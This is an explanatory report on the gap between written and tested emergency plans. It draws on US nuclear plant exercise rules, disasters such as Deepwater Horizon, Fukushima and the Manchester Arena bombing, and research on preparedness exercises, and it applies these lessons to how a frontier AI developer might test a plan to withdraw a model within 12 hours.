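# Testing versus documenting emergency and incident-response plans: nuclear plants, other high-hazard industries and AI developers

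## What does it mean to test an emergency plan rather than write one?

An emergency plan is a document that sets out who does what when an accident or serious incident occurs. Testing it means finding out whether people and equipment can do what it requires. Suppose a plan names a duty officer for every night of the year. Reading it confirms that the post exists and that someone has filled in a name, but a tester has to call the officer at 3 a.m. to find out whether the number is current, whether the officer answers and, by timing the response, how long the officer takes to be at a desk and ready to work.

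The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, looks at both records and drills. Under the NRC's *Emergency Response Organization Staffing and Augmentation System* (2026), an inspection procedure in force since July 1, 2026, inspectors check that the duty roster lists only qualified people and that the plant keeps their contact details current. They also review timed drills, including unannounced calls outside working hours. Unless the NRC has approved something else, the clock starts when the plant declares an Alert, the second-lowest class of nuclear emergency, or anything higher, and stops when the responder is ready to start the job. Inspectors may instead accept a paper check that enough staff live within the required travel time of the plant. Home addresses are good evidence that a responder could arrive in time, but they don't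 show whether the plant could reach that person by phone.

The NRC shares this work with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal role in disasters of all kinds. The NRC evaluates the plant's own staff, and FEMA evaluates the response outside the plant, according to the NRC's *About Emergency Preparedness*. The NRC traces this division to December 7, 1979, when the president gave FEMA the lead on offsite planning. In the NRC's view, the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania earlier that year had shown that plant operators and governments needed to coordinate better.

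### High-hazard systems and their plans

A high-hazard system, in the plain sense of the words, is one whose failure can kill many people or do damage on a similar scale, and can do it faster than outsiders could organize help from nothing. Nuclear plants, refineries and large dams qualify. People disagree about whether advanced AI models belong on the list, but what it takes to test a plan does not depend on the answer.

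Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. They usually run their models on servers they own or rent, and customers use the models through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can change or withdraw a model remotely. The developer's own staff also use the models, sometimes before the public does.

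Emergency plans in all these fields have much the same parts. The first is a trigger, which marks the point at which normal work stops and the emergency begins. At a nuclear plant, the trigger is an instrument reading or event that matches an emergency class. At an AI developer, it might be evidence that a model is helping users break into computer networks. The plan then assigns roles, including who commands, who takes over if that person is unavailable, and who may cut off paying customers. A notification section lists whom staff must tell, and by when. The next part covers the action to take. Around a nuclear plant this is a protective action, such as evacuation or sheltering, which reduces or prevents the public's radiation dose. An AI developer can choose throttling (limiting how much people can use a model, or which functions it offers), rollback (replacing the deployed model with an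 earlier version) or model shutdown (stopping the model from running at all, for outside users and inside the company). The last part, recovery, covers who ends the emergency, what staff must repair first, and who writes up what went wrong.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

When an operator tells the public that it "has an emergency plan", listeners may take this to mean any of four things: the plan exists, the equipment works, people can carry out the plan, or the plan would limit harm. Each is only weak evidence for the others, and nuclear plants have had cases of each of the gaps between them.

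Even confirming that a test took place can be hard, because reviewers depend on records that somebody else wrote. Between December 2010 and January 2012, a senior emergency planner at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant deliberately falsified documents about emergency drills and communication tests. A reader of the plant's files could have taken those documents as proof of testing. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists the case, with a notice of violation issued to the plant's operator, Entergy, in June 2013.

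The evidence on equipment comes mainly from surveillance tests, which are scheduled tests of standby equipment to find faults that would otherwise stay hidden until the equipment was needed. *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2010* (Lochbaum, 2011), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, draws on the agency's inspections. It describes a periodic test at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in which a vital safety system on one reactor failed. The owner fixed it but insisted that identical parts on the other two reactors could not have the same fault. NRC inspectors kept pressing until the company tested them, and both systems failed. At Diablo Canyon in California, workers repaired valves that opened too slowly, but the repair prevented other important valves from opening. The tests after the repair missed this, and the reactor ran for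 nearly 18 months with vital emergency systems disabled. A passed test is evidence only about the thing tested, under the conditions of the test, and the tests at Diablo Canyon did not cover the repair's effect on the other valves.

Working equipment is also of little use if staff don't know how to operate it. On Sunday, June 6, 2010, a fire-suppressing gas discharged into the basement of the emergency generator building at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. When the NRC sent a special inspection team, it reported that operators had declared an Alert within the required time but that the plant had been far slower to activate its emergency response organization. Workers did not know how to operate the automated system that summons responders. Staffing the response facilities took two and a half hours, twice the time in the plant's own procedures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's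 *Nuclear safety*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #37* pairs the Brunswick case with an older one at the Indian Point plant in New York, where a worker had taken home the only key to a room in the emergency response facility, a problem that reading the plan would not have revealed.

Brunswick left the fourth question open. There was no fire, both reactors kept running, and the delay hurt no one, so the event gave plenty of evidence about people but almost none about harm. This gap is usual, since no exercise releases radiation. An evacuation can also run exactly as rehearsed and still lead families into a radioactive plume if the planners misjudged the wind. Evidence that a plan would limit harm has to come from analysis of the hazard, physical or computer models, and the rare accidents in which someone used the plan.

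### A ladder of evidence

FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* divides exercises into two types. In discussion-based exercises, such as tabletops, participants only talk. In operations-based exercises (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises), they react as they would in an incident, for example by opening communications or mobilizing staff. Federal exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), recommends progressing from simple exercises to complex ones over several years. It also calls for an after-action report on each exercise, with written findings and the corrections to be made.

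The table lists these exercises, and the checks that FEMA does not class as exercises, roughly in order from weakest to strongest evidence that the whole plan would work.

| Rung | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reviewers read the plan and its records against set criteria | The plan exists, covers the required subjects and is consistent | Whether anyone can follow it, or whether the records are honest |
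| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through a scenario without operating equipment | Missing steps, unclear authority, conflicting assumptions | How fast or how well staff would act |
| Surveillance test | Technicians run standby equipment on a schedule | Hidden faults in that equipment | Whether staff would use it correctly in an accident |
| Drill | Staff practice one task or function under supervision | Speed and accuracy at that task | Whether the separate tasks fit together |
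| Functional exercise | Staff carry out their real roles in real time, without moving people or equipment in the field | Decisions, communication and command under time pressure | Travel, deployment and physical obstacles |
| Full-scale exercise | People and equipment actually deploy | Whether the organizations involved can work together on the ground | How they would respond to a surprise, or to a real hazard |
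| No-notice exercise | Organizers do not tell participants the time beforehand | Whether people answer, arrive and start without preparation | Performance in a different scenario |
| Real use | The operator carries out the plan in an actual incident | What the response achieved, sometimes including the harm it prevented | Whether the plan would cope with a different or worse incident |

Document review is the lowest level of testing, but the other levels depend on it because evaluators cannot grade a drill unless a written procedure specifies what the staff should have done. For nuclear plants, the NRC and FEMA judge both plans and preparedness against the same document, their *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019).

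FEMA lists validating plans among the uses of a tabletop exercise, but a tabletop validates only the plan's logic. A group that talks through an emergency can discover in an afternoon that two managers each believe the other gives the order. However, FEMA instructs facilitators to remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", and a manager can say "I would call the duty officer" without making the call.

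NACCHO, the association of American county and city health officials, distinguishes full-scale from functional exercises by the presence of "boots on the ground", such as firefighters who decontaminate mock victims. Even in a large exercise, controllers work from a master list of scenario events that keeps the players' activity within set boundaries, and the planners may prepare extra messages to prompt players who have not acted. Responders get no such prompts in a real accident. How much a successful exercise proves therefore depends partly on how often the controllers stepped in and whether the players knew the date in advance.

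Organizers can add surprise to any drill or exercise, so the order of the ladder is loose. An unannounced call to a single officer on a holiday weekend is better evidence about night staffing than a full-scale exercise on a Tuesday morning for which everyone has cleared the calendar. But a call doesn't test whether staff can get to the site. The NRC distinguishes call-in drills, in which staff answer, from report-in drills, in which they turn up, and its inspectors ask whether a plant supplements the calls with actual arrivals or at least a check of travel times. If nobody has ever tried a backup call-out system, the only evidence may be interviews in which inspectors, if time permits, ask a sample of staff whether they know how to use it. *Audit of NRC's Occupant Emergency Program*, by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, recommended annual unannounced full-scale evacuation drills at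 the agency's own headquarters and regional offices, with a count of who had got out.

Strong evidence about a plan's present condition also does not show that exercising improves later responses. A research review summarized in ASPR TRACIE's *Exercise Program* (2026), a federal collection of resources on health emergencies, found the evidence for such improvement unclear.

### Withdrawing an AI model within 12 hours

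Suppose that a frontier AI developer plans to withdraw a dangerous model everywhere within 12 hours, by rolling back to the previous version. (The 12-hour figure comes from a survey question that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, put to AI companies.) The time that matters is a sum:

total time = time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the right people + time to switch versions + time to confirm that the old model has stopped everywhere

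Each rung of the ladder gives evidence on some of these terms and leaves others blank.

In a document review, reviewers would check whether the plan includes the threshold that triggers withdrawal of the model, the person who may order it, and a list of every place where the model runs (the company's own app, customers' software, cloud partners and internal tools). They would also check when the time limit starts. Twelve hours from the first credible report and 12 hours from a formal decision are very different commitments, and a developer that has not chosen between them has no definite deadline to miss in a test.

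In a tabletop exercise, executives might discuss how they would handle a report that arrives late on a Saturday. They might find that the one person with authority to withdraw the model has no deputy, or that a cloud partner's contract requires notice before any change. The exercise would improve the plan, but it wouldn't measure how long the plan takes to carry out.

A surveillance test would check whether the fallback still works. Every few weeks, engineers would load the previous version, check that enough hardware is free to serve it, and confirm that current products still work with it. The developer would then find out if somebody had deleted the old model to save storage, or if a new feature crashes without the new model. A drill would also test the engineer on call, who would switch one service to the previous version while a supervisor timed it. Suppose every drill succeeds and the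 switch takes one hour. The drills have measured only one term in the sum. If executives then spend 15 hours in an actual incident arguing over whether the evidence justifies withdrawal, the total is at least 16 hours, which exceeds the developer's limit by at least four.

A functional exercise can catch this, because the people who decide have to do so in real time, while incomplete reports come in and colleagues playing customers complain. The engineers would make the switch only in a test environment. A full-scale exercise would withdraw the live model from paying users and the company's own staff, then search for copies that still respond. It gives the first measurement of the whole sequence from decision to confirmation. Because it costs money and damages goodwill, a developer may prefer to run it in one region at a quiet hour, but the evidence would then cover only those conditions.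 Running it without notice on a public holiday would also measure how long it takes to reach people who are asleep or traveling. If the organizers announce the problem themselves, the exercise doesn't test how long staff take to notice it. To measure that, the organizers would have to plant warning signs and wait for someone to see them.

Real use would supply the whole sum for one incident, but how far the result applies to others depends on the incident. A developer that withdraws a model on a weekday because of an embarrassing flaw, with its staff at their desks and no attacker, has shown that the switch works and that its managers can make an easy decision. Responding to an attack through the model at night would make different demands. Withdrawing a model in four hours also does not show that the withdrawal limited harm. The previous version may have the same fault, users may already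 have what they wanted from the model, and if thieves have copied the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, they can keep running it on machines the developer does not control.

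## Do tested plans work better in real emergencies?

Tested plans probably work better in real emergencies, but the evidence is thin given how much time hospitals, fire services and plant operators spend on exercises. Researchers usually measure what participants learned in an exercise or how confident they felt afterwards. Very few have studied how the same people performed in a real emergency. The case against untested plans is easier to make because disaster researchers and official inquiries have looked closely at what happened when organizations relied on them.

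### The case against trusting paper

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for detailed plans to clean up enormous oil spills, evacuate the area around a nuclear plant on Long Island, and protect civilians in a nuclear war. Nobody had ever done these things on the scale that the plans described, so the planners could not know from experience what would work. Clarke argued that such plans do little to guide a response but a great deal to persuade regulators, courts and neighbors that experts have the danger under control. The oil companies' plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska, for instance, counted on a response barge that was out of service when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989. Clarke did not accuse planners of lying, since they may well believe what they write.

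Clarke argues that planners make an unmanageable task look manageable by likening it to an ordinary one. For example, they treat a spill of ten million gallons as a small harbor spill that needs more boats. This criticism is strongest where nobody has relevant experience, and much weaker for, say, a hospital's plan for a bus crash. It also applies to exercises. If the organizers take their scenario from the plan, the exercise rests on the same assumptions, and everyone can perform well in a situation that will never occur.

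Disaster researchers also describe a more mundane failure, in which the plan is feasible but nobody is ready to carry it out. In *Disaster Response* (1989), the emergency physician Erik Auf der Heide discussed this "paper plan syndrome", in which managers believe they are prepared because they have finished a document. He thought a plan was worth having only if the planners made realistic assumptions about how people behave, included the other organizations that would respond, paid for the necessary equipment and time, and trained the people who would use it. For example, a plan may assume that ambulance controllers will distribute the injured among several hospitals, but in many disasters most of the injured have gone to the nearest hospital in private cars.

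Ronald Perry and Michael Lindell addressed the same problem in *Preparedness for Emergency Response* (2003), after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had led the US government to press states and cities to write terrorism plans. They worried that the push for documents was drawing attention away from planning itself, which they saw as a continuing process that includes training, exercises and agreements between organizations. A written plan records where that process stood on one date, and it can become wrong as staff leave, equipment ages and new threats appear.

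Still, writing a plan is useful in itself. A group must decide who may order an evacuation before it can write that down. People who joined after the last exercise can read the plan. Outsiders such as investigators can also use it to hold an operator accountable, by comparing what the operator promised with what it did.

Some evidence suggests that plans help even people who have not recently rehearsed. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident*, surveyed British health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, nearly all of them to the bombing of the Manchester Arena. Among staff who had not taken part in a recent exercise, 92% said that their organization's major incident plan had been useful and 79% said that they had followed it, compared with 93% and 79% of staff who had taken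 part. However, nearly half of the first group had practiced the plan at some point in the previous three years, so the survey does not clearly show that a written plan helps without practice. One trained responder described panicking for the first couple of minutes, until an action card, which sets out what to do in a given role, arrived and the responder could rely on the training. The card and the training both seem to have helped, and it is hard to separate their effects.

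### Deepwater Horizon, Fukushima and the Manchester Arena

On April 20, 2010, a blowout at an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP, which was responsible for the well, had a spill response plan for the Gulf that the federal regulator had approved the year before. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that the plan named as its wildlife expert a man who had died several years before BP submitted it. The plan also listed walruses and seals among the animals at risk, though neither lives in the Gulf, and used identical language to analyze how worst-case spills of very different sizes would affect the shoreline.

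The plan's claims about equipment mattered more. BP had claimed it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. Government scientists later estimated that about 4.9 million barrels escaped over the whole spill and that skimming vessels collected about 3% of it, or roughly 150,000 barrels in almost three months. That is less than a third of what BP had said it could recover in one day.

A careful reviewer could have found many of the faults in BP's plan without an exercise. A phone call, for example, could have revealed that the wildlife expert was dead. Members of Congress compared the plans of four other large oil companies and found them nearly identical to BP's, and three of those plans also mentioned walruses. An exercise in which vessels went out and tried to collect oil at the claimed rate might have exposed the inflated capacity, but it would not have supplied a proven way to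 seal a well a mile under water, which the industry did not have. Offshore operators now have their own exercise rules.

Japan, by contrast, began holding annual national nuclear disaster drills after a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel facility in 1999. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's independent investigation commission reported in 2012 that the drills had not assumed a severe accident or a nuclear accident combined with a natural disaster, and had become something of a formality.

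Milder scenarios left whole parts of the plan untested. Officials were supposed to run the local response from an emergency center about five kilometers from the plant. The earthquake knocked out most of the center's communications, the building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, and the staff abandoned it within four days. Japanese planning zones reached 8 to 10 kilometers from a plant, but the government evacuated everyone within 20. Hospitals inside that radius had to move patients with little help, and the commission reported that at least 60 patients died that month from complications of the evacuation. A drill in which the telephones work and the reactor cools down in time would not have tested any of this. It may also do some harm if officials take a good result as a reason not to consider worse cases.

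In Manchester, by contrast, exercises before the bombing had found some of the faults that later affected the response. At 10:31 p.m. on May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people as a concert crowd left the Arena. A public inquiry led by Sir John Saunders, a retired judge, published its volume on the emergency response in November 2022. Fire crews did not reach the Arena until more than two hours after the explosion, and only three paramedics entered the room where the bomb exploded. The police force duty officer, an inspector who had to run the early response from a control room, had far more to do than one person could manage. He declared that a marauding armed attack might be under way, which triggers a special joint plan, but did not tell the fire and ambulance services.

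The police should have expected these failures. Earlier exercises, including a large simulated terrorist attack in Manchester in May 2016, had shown that the duty officer was likely to be overloaded and that the emergency services struggled to stay in contact. The force had not solved the problem by the night of the bombing, when it happened again with real casualties.

### Inside the Manchester hospitals

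Hospital staff described their own exercises much more favorably. The region's health services had run two about two months before the attack. Exercise Elsa, on March 22, 2017, was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders, with about 400 simulated casualties. Exercise Socrates, a week later, ran in real time and simulated a suicide bombing and a shooting at Manchester airport, with 187 casualties. Both used a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would accept.

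Skryabina and colleagues interviewed 21 responders about the effects. The new plan was still in development on the night of the bombing, and one responder said they would not have decided to use it without the results of Socrates. The number of patients each hospital would take was already fixed, so ambulance controllers did not have to ring each one to ask. Another responder had learned in Socrates to keep operating theater space free for head injuries, which changed their choice of patients for surgery that night. Staff had also found and fixed a problem with blood supplies. These accounts are plausible, and they are stronger evidence than general praise because they describe specific ways the exercise affected patient care.

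The survey results are less clear. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 (86%) said that it had made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa said the same of Elsa, and three of those five had attended both. This fits the idea that acting out a response teaches more than talking about it, though the numbers are tiny. Skryabina and colleagues also compared the 36 respondents who had taken part in an exercise with the 50 who had not, on 18 measures. Only one measure differed significantly: those who had taken part gave higher ratings to how well their training had prepared them (3.61 on average, against 3.06). They did not give significantly higher ratings to their own performance (4.06 against 3.94) or to their organization's command and coordination or its communications.

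This may mean that exercises make people feel ready without making them any better. It may also mean that the benefits spread through a hospital, so that a comparison between people in the same hospitals misses them. The interviews support this second explanation. Staff who had rehearsed worked next to colleagues who had not, and some of those colleagues told them they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. Skryabina and colleagues point to the staff's experience and the support of their teams. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing hospitals that had exercised with similar hospitals that had not, after the same attack, and counting how quickly patients reached surgery and how many survived. Nobody made this comparison in Manchester.

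The study has other weaknesses. Some staff had been keen to join the exercises and may have differed from their colleagues to begin with. The survey was also voluntary, and respondents answered it months later. Every measure in it was a participant's own report, although Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence". Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked in the emergency response department of Public Health England, a government agency, and one interviewee credited the same agency with helping to test the casualty plan. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but they are a reason to want a second study by people with no connection to the exercises.

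### What the wider research measured

Researchers who evaluate training often use the Kirkpatrick model, which sorts outcomes into four levels: how participants reacted, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and what results followed. The claim that tested plans work better in real emergencies is about behavior and results, but most of the research measures only reactions and learning.

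The largest review is Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, which covers 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters and Mass-Casualty Incidents*, reviewed only full-scale exercises, while Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reviewed disaster exercises of every type. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers*, compared live exercises with cheap ones that use whiteboards to represent hospital wards and paper figures to represent patients. Exercise Socrates used ETS. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, examined how public health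 agencies can design better exercises.

| Review | Studies | How the studies judged an exercise | Evidence from real emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skryabina (2017) | 86 | Mostly knowledge, confidence and gaps in plans, soon after the exercise | "Only a few" studies |
| Pek and colleagues | 20 | 15 measured learning by people or systems; 7 asked participants for their reactions | 1 study |
| Mahdi and colleagues | 29 | Questionnaires, tests, observation, interviews and debriefs | None among the methods listed |
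| Ratwatte and colleagues | 36 | 17 used observation or debriefs, 6 before-and-after tests, 5 patient data from the exercise, 3 surveys afterwards; 5 gave no method | 1 study reported using a revised plan in a real response |
| Chambers and colleagues | 15 | Mostly participants' feedback and the organizers' own reflections | Outside the review's question |

The rows cannot be added together because the reviews overlap. For instance, Chambers and colleagues searched the 86 studies from 2017 for ones they could use. The reviews also don't give a reliable count of the studies that measured only confidence. They do show that at most a handful of studies provide evidence from real emergencies.

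Pek and colleagues found only one real-world study, of a shooting at a school in Highlands Ranch, Colorado, six months after a full-scale exercise. Its researchers recorded how responders carried out their tasks, how long they took, and how many victims died, which are the right things to measure. But they studied only one shooting, and without a comparable one where responders had not done an exercise, it's impossible to say how much of the response was due to the exercise.

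A statewide exercise provides better data, though not from a real emergency. In *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013) scored hospitals on a tabletop scenario involving hazardous materials. Hospitals that had taken part in three or more exercises in the previous three years did significantly better than the others. Hospital size, teaching status, training and the participants' years of experience made no significant difference, which is some evidence that the exercises themselves mattered. However, a hospital with an energetic emergency planner may both attend more exercises and score better in them. Agboola and colleagues also measured performance in another exercise, so the hospitals might simply have become good at tabletops.

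The quality of the studies is another problem. When Chambers and colleagues checked their 15 studies against a standard list of criteria, only six gave enough information to meet more than half of them. Ratwatte and colleagues did not assess quality at all, which is normal for their type of review. Mahdi and colleagues conclude that most exercises around the world are tabletops, although their own results list three studies of tabletops and nine of full-scale exercises. The 2026 review *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* still calls for high-quality studies and standard outcome measures.

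The claim that cheap simulations teach as much as full-scale exercises also calls for some care. Ratwatte and colleagues compared lists of reported benefits and did not test the two methods against each other. Only six of the studies they reviewed dealt with cheap simulations, and none of the six reported any outcome for teamwork, or for command and coordination, which is where the emergency services failed outside the Manchester Arena. They cite a single study for their further claim that what staff learn in such simulations carries over to real incidents. Three of the four researchers on the review had also worked on the Manchester survey.

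Exercises have a better record at finding faults. Identifying gaps in plans and procedures was the organizational benefit reported most often by the studies in Skryabina's 2017 review. Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues (2010), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, found the same kinds of problems across many American communities, including unclear leadership, weak communication with the public and poor planning for a surge of patients. Such findings are useful even without a real disaster to confirm them, because two agencies that both believe they are in charge during an exercise would very likely believe the same during a flood.

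### How an exercise can give the wrong answer

The organizers of an exercise choose what goes wrong and usually want to finish by the end of the day, so they have reason to leave out awkward combinations, such as a chemical leak during a snowstorm when the deputy is on leave. They may also build the scenario around the part of the plan they know best. Chambers and colleagues pass on advice from a team that had run more than 30 exercises, which was to design scenarios around the weaknesses that earlier exercises revealed. In Manchester, that would have meant repeatedly putting the duty officer under pressure until the force found a way to share the work.

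A hospital that knows the date of an exercise can put its best people on duty, charge its radios and postpone routine operations. Eight of the 20 exercises that Pek and colleagues reviewed also included a briefing beforehand, which might cover the plan for the day or the resources available. Organizers have legitimate reasons for giving notice, including patient safety. In one live drill that Ratwatte and colleagues describe, staff had trouble telling the actors from the real patients, which put the patients at risk. A surprise exercise in a working hospital has to be small enough, or artificial enough, to avoid this confusion.

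Exercise evaluators often come from the participating agencies or from the profession under review. They understand the work, which is an advantage, but they may have to keep working with the people they grade, and a bad grade can lose their own organization money or damage its reputation. Of the 20 exercises reviewed by Pek and colleagues, only five were reported to have trained evaluators, and only two of those reports gave details. Participants also have reasons to hide mistakes. The team that had run more than 30 exercises warned that some people may feel less comfortable making mistakes depending on who is sitting with them, and it recommended small groups of participants with similar levels of responsibility. A junior nurse, for example, may not want to tell the hospital's chief executive that the plan won't work. But Chambers and colleagues also cite another study in which groups separated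 by role could find some kinds of question harder to address.

Even an honest and demanding exercise achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. Mahdi and colleagues point out that understanding a weakness does not guarantee improvement. Eleven of the 20 studies that Pek and colleagues reviewed did not mention a debrief. Some organizers may have held one without reporting it, but it is an odd omission, because the debrief is where participants work out what to change. Skryabina and colleagues note that health services keep identifying the same lessons from exercises and from real incidents. They distinguish, as organizational researchers do, between single-loop learning, in which managers correct the particular fault, and double-loop learning, in which they also question the assumptions and policies that produced it. Giving the Manchester duty officer an assistant would be single-loop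 learning. Asking why so much of the response should depend on one inspector would be double-loop learning, though a police force might understandably put that question off.

### What ten flawless exercises can prove

Even if the scenarios are realistic, the graders are strict and the operator passes every time, a long record of success can rest on a small number of tests. American nuclear plants, for example, hold a graded exercise every two years, so 20 years of flawless performance means only ten passes.

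Let p be the chance that the plan fails on any one occasion. The chance of ten passes in a row is then (1 − p)^10. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, we set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A plan that fails 26% of the time would therefore still produce a perfect 20-year record about 5% of the time, and one that fails 10% of the time would do so about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The real failure rate may well be close to zero, but ten passes are too few to distinguish an excellent plan from one that fails fairly often.

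More exercises lower the upper limit on the failure rate, but slowly. Getting it down to 5% would take 59 passes without a failure, or 118 years at one exercise every two years. Skryabina and colleagues cite rules that require hospitals in England to hold a major live exercise every three years. On that schedule, six straight passes would take about 20 years and still leave open a failure rate of up to 39%.

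All of these figures assume that every exercise has the same chance of failure, that the results are independent of each other, and that the real emergency is of the same kind as the exercises. None of these assumptions is quite true. If the same team rehearses the same scenario ten times, the record is closer to one trial than to ten, and a single pass is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. The calculation does not apply if the real event is much worse than anything in the exercises, as it was at Fukushima. Early results can also mislead because operators change over time. They make an operator look worse than it is if it has corrected its faults after every exercise, and better than it is if it has lost experienced staff.

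Lenient grading makes the record even weaker evidence. If graders overlook half of all failures, the chance of an official pass is 1 − p/2, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 52% for p. A plan that fails half the time could then show ten passes out of ten without anyone falsifying a result.

Small tests partly make up for the shortage of trials. An operator can't stage a full-scale exercise every month, but it can call the duty officer every month without warning. If the officer answers all 240 calls over 20 years, the chance of an unanswered call is, by the same formula, no more than about 1.2%. This is strong evidence that someone will answer the phone, but the calls don't test what that person does next.

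## How are emergency plans at American nuclear plants exercised and graded?

Every two years, each nuclear plant in the United States rehearses a reactor accident, normally with the state and counties around it, while federal evaluators watch. The rules for these exercises date from the accident at Three Mile Island, where a reactor partly melted on March 28, 1979. Two days later, officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) misunderstood a radiation reading from above the plant and recommended an evacuation. Pennsylvania's governor, Dick Thornburgh, first told people nearby to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. More than 100,000 people left. County officials had plans to evacuate people within five miles and spent the weekend writing new ones for 10 and 20 miles. The NRC had never approved the state's own plan, and no rule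 required the state to seek approval.

NRC rules that took effect in November 1980 made emergency planning a condition of a license. Before it licenses a new plant, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. Operators and governments plan in most detail for the area within about ten miles of a plant, where a passing plume could expose people directly. They also plan for contaminatedFood and water, the main concern within about 50 miles.

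### Sixteen standards and a two-year cycle

The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025), a guide to methods the agency's staff will accept, sets out the sources of the requirements, chiefly 16 planning standards in section 50.47(b) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.47(b)). The first three standards cover responsibilities, staffing at the plant and outside help. The next four cover classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, communications and informing the public. Standards 8 to 10 cover facilities, accident assessment and protective actions, and 11 to 13 cover radiation doses to emergency workers, medical care and recovery. The last three cover exercises and drills, training, and keeping the plan up to date.

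The NRC treats the standards on classification, notification, assessment and protective action as the most important for risk, since a mistake in any of these areas can directly delay the protection of the public. Under standard 14, exercises must evaluate major portions of the response, drills must maintain key skills, and operators must correct the faults that either one reveals.

Appendix E to Part 50 of the same regulations sets the schedule. Within the two years before it receives a full-power license, a new plant must hold an exercise with the state and local bodies that have a role in its plan. After that, the operator must exercise its onsite plan every two years, and the offsite response organizations (the state, local and tribal bodies that protect the public) normally exercise theirs at the same time. Between exercises, the operator must run drills, including at least one that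 combines several of the main tasks, such as assessing the accident and repairing equipment. Instructors may coach the staff in these drills. Members of the public don't have to take part, so no exercise measures how long an actual evacuation would take.

The NRC changed the rules on scenarios in 2011 because exercises had become predictable. The simulated accident usually moved up through the emergency classes one at a time and ended in a large release, so players could guess what was coming from earlier exercises. Operators must now vary their scenarios over an eight-year cycle, long enough for four biennial exercises. During the cycle, players must face an armed attack on the plant, an accident with little or no release, an emergency that starts in or quickly reaches one of the two highest classes, and the loss of a large area of the plant to fire or explosion. The operator sends each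 scenario to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise.

If the NRC, after consulting FEMA, cannot find reasonable assurance based on an exercise, or cannot tell whether the plant's staff have kept their key skills, the operator must hold a remedial exercise. The state and counties must take part as much as needed to show that they have fixed the problems. If the NRC finds that preparedness around an operating plant no longer provides reasonable assurance, and nobody corrects the deficiencies within four months, the commissioners decide whether to shut the reactor down. In 1983 they voted three to two to let Indian Point, north of New York City, keep running even though one county had refused to take part in the emergency plan.

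### One exercise, hour by hour

An exercise largely tests how quickly and accurately staff turn instrument readings into a message that officials can use. Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, which are thresholds, fixed in advance and observable at that plant, that put an event in one of four classes. From least to most serious, the classes are Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency.

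Once information is available showing that an action level has been exceeded, the operator must be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes. It must then be able to notify the responsible state and local agencies within 15 minutes of the declaration. The times and events in the example below are invented, but the steps and limits are those of a real exercise. The control room crew works in a simulator, and controllers feed in the readings.

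| Time | What happens | What the evaluators record |
|---|---|---|
| 8:20 | Instruments show a coolant leak large enough for an Alert | The time for classification starts |
| 8:31 | The shift manager declares an Alert | Classification: success, after 11 minutes |
| 8:43 | A communicator calls the state and counties | Notification: success, after 12 minutes |
| 9:40 | A pump fails, and readings reach the level for a Site Area Emergency | The time for classification starts again |
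| 9:52 | The emergency director declares a Site Area Emergency | Classification: success |
| 10:05 | The communicator calls, but the form wrongly reports a release of radiation | Notification: failure, though on time |
| 11:10 | The reactor loses all cooling | The time for classification starts again |
| 11:18 | The emergency director declares a General Emergency | Classification: success |
| 11:24 | The plant recommends evacuating everyone within two miles, and everyone within five miles downwind | Recommendation: success |
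| 11:31 | One call passes on both the declaration and the recommendation | Two notifications: both successes |

The plant succeeded in seven of its eight opportunities. The two time limits run one after the other, so a crew that declares an emergency after 14 minutes and notifies the county 14 minutes later counts as two successes, even though the county has waited 28 minutes. That delay matters far more in an accident that releases radiation within the hour than in one that develops over a day.

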